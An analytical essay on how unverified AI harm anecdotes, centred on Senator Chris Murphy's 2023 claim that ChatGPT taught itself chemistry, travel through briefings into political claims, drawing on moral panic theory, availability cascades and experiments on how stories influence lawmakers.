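# How unverified AI harm anecdotes become political claims and policy

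## From an incident report to a political claim

Politicians learn about the dangers of artificial intelligence partly from harm anecdotes, which are reports of one or a few events in which an AI system supposedly caused harm or nearly did. They hear these reports in briefings, demonstrations, committee hearings and news stories, often before anyone has checked them, and some of the reports become general claims about what AI does or will do. Some are later discredited, including a 2023 story about a rogue US Air Force drone, while others prove accurate and many remain unresolved. Critics often call the alarm a moral panic, meaning a surge of public concern out of proportion to the measured harm. Whether that label fits depends on how the reports spread, which details are lost along the way, and how much policy is based on them.

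A small, well-documented example began on the night of 26 March 2023, when Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, wrote on Twitter that ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI had released four months earlier, had "taught itself to do advanced chemistry". He said that nobody had programmed it to learn the subject, and that it "decided to teach itself" and then shared the knowledge with anyone who asked. He ended the post with "Something is coming. We aren't ready."

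AI researchers objected within hours. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, called the description "dangerously misinformed" and added that "every sentence is incorrect". Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's Ethical AI team, asked the senator not to spread misinformation. Gizmodo (2023) printed the original post and Murphy's first reply, in which he said that it is easy to "terminology shame" policymakers and that he was "pretty sure" he had the premise right. He now gave that premise as the idea that handing so many human functions to AI could be disastrous. In further replies he said that he had used shorthand and that his critics wanted to bully lawmakers out of regulating. In *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*, Mitchell regretted her tone but found the accusation of bullying strange, since she and many of the others favoured the same transparency and accountability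 that Murphy was asking for.

### Where the chemistry came from

Claims like Murphy's tend to pass through five steps: an event or a test, a first report of it, a briefing, a public claim, and sometimes a policy. Information can be lost at each step.

In the first of a series of real tests, Jablonka and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, an older OpenAI language model with no special grounding in chemistry, by training it a little further on a few examples from a chemistry dataset (*Is GPT-3 All You Need for Machine Learning for Chemistry?*, 2022). In three case studies (polymers, porous materials called metal-organic frameworks, and molecules that switch form under light), the model was competitive with the baseline methods, even when its only input was the name of the chemical. It could also propose a molecule with properties the researchers had specified. A February 2023 preprint, *Is GPT-3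 all you need for low-data discovery in chemistry?*, extended the comparison to many more tasks. The published version, *Leveraging large language models for predictive chemistry*, reported that the fine-tuned model matched or beat conventional machine learning, particularly where data were scarce.

That result is surprising, but it depended on several conditions. People picked the problems, wrote the questions and did the fine-tuning. The model was GPT-3, not ChatGPT. It was compared with other machine-learning methods, and its advantage was largest with small datasets. The evidence on ChatGPT itself was thinner. Chemists who replied to Murphy called its chemistry "superficial and often wrong", according to Vice's *For the Love of God, AI Chatbots Can’t ‘Decide’ to Do Anything*, but this was an impression that nobody had backed with measurements.

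People who repeat a result that others produced first drop the conditions behind it, and often drop the source next. The Daily Beast's *This Tweet Is Proof Lawmakers Aren’t Ready for the AI Boom* reported, citing an unnamed person close to the matter, that Murphy had taken his claim from a presentation by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit known for its campaign against the harms of social media. Their talk was a briefing, meaning a presentation, demonstration or private report given to inform officials, lawmakers or journalists. The Center's *The AI Dilemma* (2023) describes how the organisation turned the worries of people inside AI labs into "a cohesive story" and showed the slides to heads of institutions and major media organisations in New York, Washington and San Francisco. Boing Boing (2023) dates the recorded version to 9 March.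 The Center released it as a podcast on 24 March, two days before Murphy's post. The Daily Beast did not report whether Murphy attended the presentation in person or watched a recording.

In The Singju Post's transcript of the talk, Harris announces a discovery made, "I believe, last week", that these models had "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry". He says ChatGPT was better at research chemistry than many systems trained for the purpose. He names no paper, and only the subject and date suggest that he meant the February preprint. The origins of the talk as a whole are even harder to check. According to The Great Simplification's *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript* (2026), the talk started with calls from people inside the labs in January 2023, and in The Singju Post's transcript of a later interview, Harris recalls interviewing the "top 100 people in AI". Insiders can have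 excellent reasons to stay anonymous, and they may well have been right, but a senator's staff cannot call them to check.

Harris also linked the chemistry to a specific harm. He told the audience that anyone who wanted to know how to make nerve gas from what Home Depot sells now had that ability, because it had gone out to over 100 million people. He cited no test of whether a model could guide an amateur through the synthesis of a nerve agent, which is very different from predicting the properties of a polymer from a handful of examples. The 100 million figure is a count of users and doesn't show how many of them asked for such instructions, or how many got an answer that would have worked.

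That example lacks a denominator, meaning the number of uses, users or test runs among which the reported cases occurred. Without one, the story and the large number beside it don't give a rate. The same talk included a statistic that had a denominator but described it too broadly. Harris said half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance that humans go extinct because they cannot control AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt examined the survey data in *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, for Techdirt. The survey had 738 respondents, 17% of those invited, and asked only some of them about extinction. Of the 162 people who answered the question about failure to control AI, 81 chose 10% or more. So "half" is accurate for those 162 people, but not for "AI researchers" in general.

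The journalist Kara Swisher raised the small number of responses with Harris, who replied, "Don't trust one survey." The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023) points out that weeks later he co-wrote a *New York Times* essay that relied on the survey. But the article is also careless with the numbers. It complains that only 3% of the 4,271 experts contacted answered the question "at all", without mentioning that most respondents never saw it.

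### What the post got right and wrong

The wording changed again between Harris's talk and Murphy's post, mostly in ways that strengthened the claim. The talk already included "taught themselves", but the post added "decided". It left out "I believe" and Harris's earlier caveat that he was "not saying that they're agentic", meaning that he was not crediting the models with minds or goals of their own. Oddly, the post also left out the nerve gas, the one concrete harm that might have explained its menacing tone.

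Part of what remained was true. No engineer at OpenAI had written rules of chemistry into ChatGPT, and language models do perform tasks that nobody explicitly trained them to do. Vice harshly criticized the post but conceded this point, attributing the ability to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from the material in the conversation. Jablonka and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their model started without chemistry-specific training.

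The false part of the claim is that ChatGPT decided to learn chemistry. OpenAI trained the system to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of human writing, plenty of which was about chemistry. Nor did ChatGPT choose to make its knowledge available. The linguist Emily Bender told Gizmodo that it answers the public's questions "because OpenAI put that kind of interface on it". The distinction affects who seems responsible. If unforeseen abilities come out of training, the obvious remedy is to test models before release and hold the developer accountable for what turns up. Saying that the machine decided to acquire them makes the developer look more like a bystander.

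Still, "every sentence is incorrect" goes too far. "Nobody programmed it to learn complicated chemistry" is fair on an ordinary reading, and "We aren't ready" is a judgement that facts about training data cannot refute. Dismissals need checking too, including the Daily Beast's, which went further than Mitchell's. It compared ChatGPT to the predictive text on a phone, incapable of teaching itself anything, and attributed it in part to "GPT-3.4", a model that never existed. The comparison is poor because predictive text cannot compete with specialised software on the properties of metal-organic frameworks, as the language model did.

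### The last step

The link from the public claim to policy is the hardest to establish. On 13 April, less than three weeks after the post, Axios' *Scoop* (2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was circulating a framework for AI legislation. To show the mood among lawmakers, it quoted Murphy's view of the AI boom, "Something is coming" and "We aren't ready", without his claim about chemistry. That summer the Senate AI Working Group held three educational briefings for senators, the last of which was classified and open to the whole chamber. In September Schumer held a closed-door forum, where Harris and Raskin were among the invited speakers. They and Barcay described it afterwards in the episode *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington*. The episode includes a correction, because Harris had said that GPT-3 could not find vulnerabilities in code when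 it could, which made the newer models look like a bigger advance than they were.

So the briefers reached the room where senators discussed legislation, but nothing in this record ties the chemistry claim to a line of any bill. The claim may not have mattered much even to Murphy. By 2025 he was accusing AI companies of a "fraud" that could bring mass job loss (Perrigo, 2025, *TIME100 AI 2025*). In September 2026, after a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted Murphy on a "blind race to build a death machine first". A politician who is already worried will pick up anecdotes that fit, so the post could as easily have been a result of his concern as a cause of it.

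### Sorting the evidence

Raskin advised his listeners to see the demos and papers in the talk as "essentially one mega demo". This is bad advice for anyone who has to write law, because the talk mixed very different kinds of evidence. It mentioned scammers who had begun to use cloned voices. That is an incident, a real-world event in which an AI system contributes to harm or unauthorised action. The chemistry most likely came from an evaluation, a test under conditions that researchers arrange, often with invented people and companies. Raskin also described pasting an email server's code into GPT and getting back a working program to exploit its flaws. That is a demonstration, in which someone shows a system doing something, generally on an example they chose. The talk also described "AlphaPersuade", an imagined AI that plays persuasion games against itself until it outdoes every human.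 This was a thought experiment, a case that somebody reasons about without running anything. Raskin called AlphaPersuade "completely possible with today's technology" but gave no instance of anyone having built it.

An incident proves that something can happen outside the laboratory, but a single incident is little evidence of how often it does. An evaluation can measure how often it happens under the test conditions. A demonstration shows that something is possible but leaves out the failed attempts. A thought experiment can show at most that an idea is coherent. A retelling becomes misleading when it presents one of these kinds of evidence as another, as when a result from fine-tuned GPT-3 is repeated as a fact about a product on 100 million screens.

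A report of any kind counts as confirmed if records or the responsible party support it, debunked if someone has shown it to be false or its author has withdrawn it, and unresolved if outsiders cannot check it. One post may contain or draw on reports of all three kinds. GPT-3's results in chemistry are confirmed. The claim that ChatGPT decided to learn is debunked, and Murphy partly withdrew it himself when he called it shorthand. The nerve gas claim is unresolved because Harris offered nothing that outsiders could examine. A counter-charge from Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser on AI policy, is also unresolved. He told VentureBeat that Murphy was sincere but had fallen for "an organized campaign of fear-mongering", which he classed as disinformation, adding, "I don't know by who." The Center had organised and advertised a tour, but he gave no evidence that anyone on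 it knowingly spread falsehoods.

Whether an incident happened is a separate question from whether it supports a general claim, and people on both sides of the Murphy affair confused the two. When critics attacked his claim about ChatGPT's chemistry, Murphy defended his premise about outsourcing human functions to AI. That premise may be right, but a chatbot's skill at chemistry was never much evidence for it, so disproving the chemistry claim does not weaken it. Likewise, proof that ChatGPT decides nothing does not make it harmless, and Bender thought that it posed "a large risk to our information ecosystem".

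A true report can also be too little evidence for the claim it is used to support. At a later Senate hearing on AI in schools, Senator Chris Murphy, speaking as the father of two teenagers, doubted that there was "any way to overhype the damage" AI had already done to children's ability to succeed, according to his office. Even if he described his own children accurately, only a study of many other families could show whether their children are affected in the same way.

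## Theories of moral panic and how they apply to technology

In *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), the sociologist Stanley Cohen examined Britain's reaction to seaside scuffles in 1964 between two youth subcultures, the Mods and the Rockers, and asked why a few fights had caused so much alarm. His term, moral panic, is now a common reply to warnings of many kinds, including warnings about AI. Cohen and later theorists also made claims about who starts a panic, how it spreads and how it ends, and most of these claims can be tested against evidence.

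### Folk devils and five criteria

*Moral Panic Analysis* (Critcher, 2008) divides Cohen's account into six steps. A condition, event or group comes to look like a threat to society's values. The mass media present it in a stereotyped way. Editors, bishops and politicians take a stand against it, and accredited experts offer diagnoses and cures. The authorities find a way to cope, and finally the threat fades or gets worse. Reporters exaggerate what happened, predict worse to come and turn a name such as "Mod" into a symbol of menace. Cohen thought the ordinary habits of newsmaking explained this without any conspiracy. The people at the centre of the panic become "folk devils", who stand for whatever seems to be going wrong. The theory Cohen drew on also implied that Mods and Rockers would start to see themselves as the warring gangs they read about, but this proved hard to show.

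In 1994 Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda offered five criteria instead of a sequence. Concern is rising worry about a group's behaviour, which may show up in polls, coverage or lobbying. Hostility means that people treat the group as an enemy of respectable society. Consensus means that at least a sizeable part of society agrees that the threat is real and that the group is causing it. Disproportion means that concern exceeds what the objective harm justifies, and volatility means that the episode erupts and subsides quickly. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, adds that people treat the episode as a symptom of some wider malaise, a quality present in Murphy's "Something is coming".

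A case can fail any of these tests. Murphy's post about ChatGPT did poorly on the test of consensus because AI researchers contradicted it within hours. In *Moral panics and disproportionality*, Goode (2008) finds it difficult to imagine a moral panic without a folk devil, but it is unclear whether the folk devil in this case was the chatbot or the company that built it. Garland thinks that open disagreement has become normal and that many episodes now look more like culture wars, in which the accused answer back. Alarm about AI that lasted for years would fail the test of volatility, whether or not it was justified. Counts of news stories can show whether concern surged and subsided, but not whether it was excessive.

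Goode and Ben-Yehuda also compared three explanations of who drives a panic. In the grassroots model, the anxiety starts with the public. In the elite-engineered model, a powerful group promotes a fear it knows is exaggerated to distract people from problems it cannot or will not solve. In the interest-group model, organizations at the middle levels of power, such as professional associations, religious groups and the police, drive the panic. Goode and Ben-Yehuda thought elites mattered least and the most effective panics combine public feeling with middle-class agitation.

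These explanations imply different sequences of events. If the public leads, polls should show worry rising before coverage and hearings do. If an elite leads, its private papers should show that it did not believe its own warnings. If interest groups lead, their arguments should appear first in their own material and only later in politicians' speeches, which is roughly the route the chemistry claim took from Tristan Harris's talk to Murphy's post. Researchers have often lacked the evidence to choose between these explanations. Counting headlines does not show whether the public was afraid, but *Conceptualizing Moral Panic through a Moral Economy of Harm* (Hier, 2002) reports the sociologist Sheldon Ungar's complaint that researchers use media coverage or new laws as a stand-in for public concern.

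### How an availability cascade works

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains, without appealing to hysteria, why a sensible person would accept a claim that nobody has checked. It starts from the availability heuristic, the mental shortcut by which people judge an event more likely the more easily they can think of an example. In an availability cascade, repetition makes a claim seem more plausible, which leads people to repeat it further.

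The informational part of a cascade works through honest belief. Suppose Ames thinks an abandoned waste dump is dangerous. Barr has doubts but no data, and takes Ames's opinion as evidence. Cotton would have dismissed the idea, but sees two believers and starts to take it seriously. Douglas sees three and accepts it without further thought, and Entin reasons that so many friends cannot all be wrong. Each of them behaves reasonably, since checking takes time and effort and other people often do know something. But the four opinions Entin relies on all derive from Ames's. Kuran and Sunstein add that one speaker repeating a claim can have much the same effect as a new believer.

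The reputational part does not require belief. Suppose instead that Cotton privately thinks the dump is harmless but endorses the alarm to avoid seeming callous or stupid. Douglas cannot see Cotton's doubts and counts Cotton as a third believer. Cotton's insincere agreement becomes evidence for Douglas, and anyone who still disagrees is under more pressure to explain why. Officials have a particular reason to go along. One who thinks a chemical spill is harmless may still express concern in case the public later decides it was dangerous.

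Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start cascades on purpose availability entrepreneurs. In one common pattern, a group supplies information to members of Congress, who hold hearings at which the group testifies. Journalists spread the message, citizens write and call, and eventually a law or regulation may follow. Starting a cascade doesn't take much malice. The suicide rate between Thanksgiving and New Year is not unusually high, but American media report a holiday rise every Christmas, often relying on suicide hotlines, which find it a good season for raising funds. The people who run the hotlines want to save lives, and Kuran and Sunstein think that many, perhaps most, availability entrepreneurs more or less believe their own warnings.

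If a cascade is at work, belief in a claim should grow as more people repeat it, even without new evidence. People with good information of their own should resist the claim, as AI researchers did when they read Murphy's post. Where reputation matters, people should express less alarm in a secret poll than in public. The consensus should also give way easily when contradicted, because it rests on little information. If many officials had each examined the records and reached the same view, that would not be a cascade, however quickly the view spread.

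Cascades can also make people complacent. Kuran and Sunstein describe someone who pretends to be unworried for fear of annoying a prominent columnist, and point out that such behaviour can lead most of a society to dismiss a grave risk. A lawmaker who kept quiet about AI to avoid looking gullible would be doing the same thing. Murphy's complaint that people "terminology shame" policymakers describes this kind of pressure, whether or not it was fair to his critics.

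### One murder and 1.5 million children

In *Threatened Children* (1990), the sociologist Joel Best treated claims-making as a kind of rhetoric in which campaigners name and define a problem, explain why it is urgent, and prescribe a remedy. A harm anecdote matters most in the first step, where an extreme example comes to define the problem. Campaigners then cite a large number of cases, and the audience imagines that all of them are like the example.

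Best studied the American campaign over missing children. In 1981 a stranger abducted and murdered Adam Walsh, a boy in Florida, and his parents became prominent activists. The campaign claimed that 1.5 million children disappeared or were abducted in the United States every year. A 1982 federal law set up a national system for recording missing persons, and a 1984 law created the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Polls from the mid-1980s showed widespread concern about child safety, although people tended to think that others were the ones in danger. According to Critcher, the media attacked the excessive claims from 1985 onward, and attention declined.

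The murder was real, but pairing it with the total was misleading because "disappeared" could cover teenagers who ran away for a night and children hidden by one parent from the other, as well as children taken by strangers. The total therefore could not tell parents how likely their own child was to be killed as Adam Walsh was. Estimating that risk would require sorting the cases by type and comparing the number of abductions by strangers with the number of children in the country. Best's account implies that the example used to define a problem will be much worse than the typical case counted, which a random sample of the cases could test. Harris similarly paired nerve gas with 100 million users, but without an actual case.

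### From radio to chatbots

The Danish media scholar Kirsten Drotner coined the term "media panic" for the alarm that greets a new medium. In her account, the media both start the debate and carry it. The tone is emotional, people call the medium either good or bad, and they worry mostly about the young. The campaigners tend to represent professional, religious or political groups with something at stake. A chapter in *Moral Panics, Social Fears, and the Media* compares this model with British historical research and proposes revisions to make it comprehensive. The model's emphasis on the young is its weak point when applied to AI. That emphasis suits worries about homework and chatbot companions, but neither Harris's nerve gas story nor Murphy's fear of outsourcing human functions was about children. If adults worry mainly about their own jobs and safety, Drotner's model explains little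 of their worry.

*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) gives politicians and scientists a larger role in moral panics. It opens with the American paediatrician Mary Preston, who studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and concluded in 1941 that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Americans owned 17 million radios in 1932 and 44 million by 1940, and one expert on child study complained that "no locks will keep this intruder out".

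Orben's cycle has four stages. First, the public worries about a new technology, often because people assume that technology changes society and that society can do little to steer it. In one study, 53% of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that nobody can stop. Second, politicians win attention by standing up for children against an industry, but leave scientists to find the solution. Third, the scientists have no theory that carries over from the previous technology, so they start again with a crude question, such as whether radio makes children anxious. They ask only later which children, which programmes and in what circumstances. Fourth, another technology arrives before they have useful answers, and the cycle restarts.

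Orben's cycle is mainly a theory of why research fails, and it leaves open whether the technology does harm. She takes seriously David Collingridge's warning that by the time a technology's bad effects are apparent, society has adapted to it so thoroughly that control is slow and expensive. According to the University of Cambridge, she and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell have since argued in *Science* that research on digital harms moves too slowly for governments to hold technology companies to account. Evidence could still contradict the cycle. It implies that attention moves on because a newer technology has appeared, not because research has settled the matter, and that studies of the new technology largely ignore studies of the old. A fear that persisted alongside newer ones, or that ended because good evidence refuted it, would not fit.

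The historical examples used to support such cycles are also selective. Radio addiction is included because the fear now seems quaint. Leaded petrol was once a new technology too, and Kuran and Sunstein recall that regulators banned it after a cost-benefit study showed how toxic it was. A list of only the fears that faded cannot show how often fears fade, so it cannot be used to estimate how likely the next one is to fade.

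### Can anyone measure disproportion?

Someone has to know how large a harm is to call the reaction to it excessive. Garland points out that the label "moral panic" almost always comes from outsiders, because people in one do not think they are overreacting. The label has also become more common. By one count that Hier cites, Britain's national press used it 11 times in 1989 and 89 times in 1993.

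Philip Jenkins, who has written several books on moral panics, nearly used the idea to dismiss a true warning. Garland recounts that Jenkins set out to write a book debunking the claim that child pornography on the web was a major problem. His research convinced him that the problem was real and that the public had neglected it, and he tried to raise concern about it in *Beyond Tolerance* (2001).

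Some critics reject the idea of proportion. Simon Watney, who wrote about the reaction to AIDS, argued that a sociologist who calls a reaction excessive is only comparing it with his own view of the world. Cornwell and Linders, who studied the alarm over LSD in the 1960s, called the concept "virtually useless". Goode replies that critics who think proportion can't be measured cannot also claim, as Cornwell and Linders did, that the alarm over LSD was proportionate to the threat.

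Goode looks for disproportion by comparing one harm with another. He argues that alcohol also caused hallucinations and reckless behaviour in the 1960s, and irreparable harm to unborn children, yet drew nothing like the outrage that LSD did. He also lists warning signs, such as atrocity stories that turn out to be false, rare outcomes that people cite as typical, and words like "epidemic" and "plague". In 1967 *Science* published what Goode considers a shoddy study linking LSD to chromosome damage, and the news spread across the country. The detailed refutation in 1971 got far less attention. A false story removes support from the claim it was supposed to prove, but heated language is weak evidence of disproportion, because people also use it about real dangers. Goode also says that disproportion does not mean that an activity is harmless.

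Garland's position seems the most defensible. He thinks that careful research can often establish how much harm there is, but that how bad the harm is remains partly a moral question. Even the empirical part can be hard. Stuart Hall and colleagues claimed that street robberies had not increased when Britain became alarmed about "mugging" in 1972 and 1973, and the criminologist P. J. Waddington disputed their analysis of the robbery statistics. Harms that AI has not yet caused have no such statistics. A critic can show that a particular report is false or that a number lacks a denominator, but cannot calculate how disproportionate the fear of a future event is.

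### Who gains from fear of AI

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, holds that fear of generative AI follows a panic cycle familiar from earlier technologies, while AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit in Berlin that studies automated decision-making, holds that AI companies gain from warnings of future risk. A warning that a product could become dangerously powerful also advertises its power, and can draw attention away from harm the product does now.

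ITIF argues by analogy, so its case depends on how well it chose the earlier examples. The case would be stronger if fear of AI faded while use grew and measured harm stayed low. Fading fear alone would be weak evidence, because Critcher's list of reasons panics end includes new laws and successful efforts to control the problem, and fear of a real danger could rise and fall in the same way.

AlgorithmWatch's argument resembles the elite-engineered model, but a company can profit from a warning that it sincerely believes. Showing that executives engineered the fear would require evidence that they privately thought it exaggerated. A company that expects strict regulation may instead prefer to play down the danger. According to Kuran and Sunstein, oil and shipping companies did this after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when they complained that environmentalists were crying wolf.

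Neither motive determines whether a report is true. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a spokesperson for chemical manufacturers who releases data showing that Love Canal, a contaminated neighbourhood in New York State, is safe. Most listeners would discount the data because of who released it, and some might suspect a cover-up. The source is a good reason to test the water again, but it doesn't show whether the water is safe. The suicide hotlines had honourable motives and still helped to spread a false story. Harris's warning about nerve gas may have brought attention to his nonprofit or made OpenAI's product look more powerful, but neither effect is evidence for or against the warning.

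## Experiments on how single stories affect lawmakers and the public

The order of events in the Murphy affair cannot show whether Tristan Harris's talk changed the senator's mind. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly choosing who hears a story. Those who hear it and those who don't are then alike on average in everything else, so a later difference between them is probably due to the story.

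### The arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting because facial recognition software had wrongly matched his driver's licence photo to footage of the thief. The city later settled his lawsuit, and the story counts as confirmed. An experiment on American lawmakers used the story in late 2021.

Schiff and Schiff, who direct a laboratory on AI governance at Purdue University, worked with a nonpartisan think tank to email the offices of all US state legislators, about 7,300 of them. Each office was randomly assigned one of six messages. The messages either told a story, offered expert information with a fact sheet, or, as a control, only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each of these three types had two versions, one stressing economic and geopolitical competition and the other stressing ethics and social effects.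 One story was about Williams's arrest, and another was about growing competition between the United States and China. All the messages invited the legislator to a webinar about AI that December.

Schiff and Schiff recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on the material, registered for the webinar or attended it. In *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, they report that stories raised engagement by 34% over the control and expert information raised it by 28%, and they treat the two as equally effective. Ethical messages did as well as economic ones. Offices in better-resourced legislatures engaged more, as did those in states with less experience of AI policy.

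These percentages are relative to the control group, and Schiff and Schiff's summary does not give the underlying rates. A 34% rise could take engagement from 3% to 4% or from 30% to 40%. *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, another email trial from 2021, suggests that the lower figures are more realistic for clicks. In that trial, which concerned behavioural health, 18.7% of 6,509 state legislators viewed the first email, 3.2% clicked a link and 0.3% asked for a consultation. If a control group clicked at that rate, a 34% rise would mean about one extra click for every hundred emails. The trial also illustrates how poorly one kind of engagement predicts another. One version of the email was viewed by 22.8% of its recipients and another by 14.9%, but almost identical shares clicked (3.3% and 3.2%).

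Engagement also doesn't show that legislators believed a story, let alone that it would affect their votes. A staffer may have clicked on the Williams story out of curiosity, or to check it. The control email contained little about AI to click on, so part of the rise may have come from offering something relevant to read. The 34% is an average across the stories, including the one about China, which was not a harm anecdote. No office received a false story, so the experiment did not test whether legislators would notice one.

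A story's effect may also depend on whose it is. *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* (Brennen, 2025) describes five randomised trials at Penn State, each involving between 5,946 and 11,212 emails to state and federal policymakers about substance use. When senders told of their own experience or their reasons for studying the subject, more recipients clicked on the fact sheet. Telling somebody else's story didn't help, and sometimes recipients opened, clicked and replied less. Elizabeth Long, who led the study, suspects that policymakers find other people's stories inauthentic, though the trials measured only what policymakers did with the emails.

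The think tank was borrowing Williams's story too, so the two sets of results are hard to reconcile. One possible explanation is that the Penn State team wrote to lawmakers it had already identified as champions of the issue, who were interested without a story, whereas many state legislators in 2021 had probably given AI little thought.

### Briefings on real bills

The political scientist Adam Zelizer (2018) ran an experiment closer to actual lawmaking in *Legislating while Learning*. In 2015, as a doctoral student, he became an unpaid intern for the veterans' caucus of a southern state legislature, which he does not name. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and met 76 members of the lower house, discussing four randomly chosen bills with each. The members received a one-page report on each bill, covering the problem, the cost and the proposed change in the law. One bill would have stopped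 students in military training from losing a scholarship for taking extra courses.

Zelizer then compared the bills each legislator had been briefed on with those they had not. Legislators cosponsored a bill in 74 of 912 cases without a briefing (8.1%) and in 41 of 304 cases with one (13.5%). The increase is more than 60% in relative terms but only about five percentage points. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), he said that talking to 20 legislators convinced one of them to cosponsor a bill, and called the effect "relatively modest".

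One of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting error, and Zelizer's briefings were critical of it. The bill's sponsor removed the error after the briefings and appealed for cosponsors during the floor debate. Among legislators who had not heard the briefing, 78% cosponsored the bill and 93% voted for it. Both figures were about 16 percentage points lower among those who had heard it. The warning seems to have reduced support even after the sponsor fixed the error, although Zelizer cautions that he singled out this bill after the fact and that it may not be typical. The cosponsorship result was also not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

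Zelizer repeated the experiment in 2016 to see whether the effect of a briefing spread. Many legislators shared an office suite, and he estimated that the effect on a briefed legislator's officemate was about 60% of the direct effect. For every five legislators persuaded by a briefing, about three others were persuaded through an officemate. Zelizer could not tell whether the officemates learned something about the bill or just copied a colleague. If they copied, the process resembles a small availability cascade.

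The effect of a briefing can depend on who gives it. In the 2016 experiment, Zelizer briefed some legislators as a staffer, and a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues gave others the same information. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer 2023) found that the staffer's briefings raised support by about four percentage points, while the campaigner's did not raise it. Three more experiments, with professional lobbyists for colleges in a northeastern state, also found no effect. Camp and colleagues think that legislative staff are more credible to legislators. If so, the Center for Humane Technology, as an outside campaigner, should have found it harder to persuade legislators than their own staff would have.

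It is unclear how far these findings apply to AI. Zelizer tested technical information, not stories. Nearly everyone likes veterans, few people had strong views about these bills, and the legislature had little staff. He doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's position on a famous issue such as Obamacare. AI was obscure in most statehouses when Schiff and Schiff sent their emails, but legislators in 2026 have heard a great deal about it, so one more story may influence them less.

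### Vivid cases and base rates

Journalists often illustrate a general problem with a few individual cases, which communication researchers call exemplars. These researchers have studied what happens when exemplars conflict with the base rate, meaning how common each kind of outcome is.

In *Exaggerated Versus Representative Exemplification in News Reports* (1994), Rhonda Gibson and Dolf Zillmann wrote eight versions of a magazine report on carjacking, using cases at four levels from fairly typical to extreme and either precise or vague general statistics. Readers of the most extreme cases overestimated how often carjackers kill their victims, even though the report also described the true rates. In a later presentation, Zillmann (2020) argues that the influence of such cases grows with time, because an upsetting case remains easy to recall when people judge a risk. This fits *Memory and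 comprehension of narrative versus expository texts*, a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) of more than 33,000 participants, which found that people understand and remember stories better than essays.

One remedy is to choose cases in proportion to how often they occur. In *Effects of exemplification in news reports on the perception of social issues*, some participants read only about failing family farms, while others read about failing and successful farms in their true proportions. A briefer could try the same with facial recognition, telling one story of a wrongful arrest alongside the right number of stories in which the software made no mistake or an officer caught the mistake in time. But nobody can work out that number without a count of the searches police have run.

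Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, pooled earlier experiments and found that anecdotes persuade more than statistics when people are emotionally engaged, but less when they are not, as when the threat is mild or affects someone else. If so, a story should add more to a warning about nerve gas than to one about errors in a benefits database.

A story may not persuade people even when its subject is frightening. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), 1,654 American parents read either a letter from an imagined person or child of the future or a factual report on climate change. Support for climate policy differed by 0.05 points or less between the letters and the report on a seven-point scale, well within chance. Because the letters were invented, the result does not show that a real victim's story would also fail, but it counts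 against the idea that any narrative will move people.

### When a story supplies the cause

A story can also mislead by giving true facts a false explanation. Charles and Kendall (2023) tested this in *Causal Narratives* with about 1,000 Americans recruited online. Participants saw a small table of past results with three columns: a choice (blue or green), a payoff (high or low) and an item called X, which was one of two symbols. In the basic version, the choice made no difference to the payoff, which was high half the time for both colours. But one symbol, here called the marker, appeared only when the choice was blue and the payoff was high.

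Some participants then read the following advice. The marker appears only with blue, and whenever it appears the payoff is high, so choose blue more often. Both facts are true, but the recommendation doesn't follow, because the marker does not cause the high payoff. A person who believes that blue produces the marker and the marker produces the payoff can do the arithmetic correctly and still go wrong:

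- With blue, the marker appears half the time, and the payoff is then always high. Without the marker, the payoff is high in one case out of three. So the chance of a high payoff seems to be ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓ = ⅔.
- With green, the marker never appears, so the chance seems to be ⅓.

The true chance is ½ for both.

Participants decided how often to play each colour, and straying from an even split cost them money. The advice raised the average share of blue by about 10 percentage points. Another story, based on the same table, presented the missing marker as a threat that green could counteract, and lowered the share of blue by about as much. In a further version, green was the better choice, but the story in favour of blue still led people to play blue more often.

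However, telling participants to choose blue more often, with no explanation, had about the same effect as telling them the story. Charles and Kendall think the instruction prompted people to find the misleading pattern for themselves, because it had less effect when the marker was unrelated to the choice or the payoff. Some participants were also careless or eager to please. About half moved at least slightly towards a story plainly contradicted by the table in front of them, though the main effect remained when Charles and Kendall excluded these people.

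In a second set of experiments, participants wrote their own advice. They earned more if later participants found it helpful, and they had no incentive to deceive anyone. Sound advice was most common, but some participants wrote false causal stories and followed them at their own expense. In some cases, they bid more for the chance to pass on their stories than participants with sound advice bid to pass on theirs.

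The experiments are an imperfect guide to briefings on AI, because Charles and Kendall deliberately removed everything participants might have known or felt about the subject. Their participants could also check the story against a complete table of results. People who hear a single AI harm anecdote rarely have such a table, so they are less able to spot a bad explanation.

### After a correction

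People often keep relying on a claim after they learn that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In 1994 Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many participants still used the paint and gas to explain features of the fire. They did so less when the messages also offered a different cause, such as arson. A correction that only denies the false detail leaves people without another explanation, so they can still fall back on that detail.

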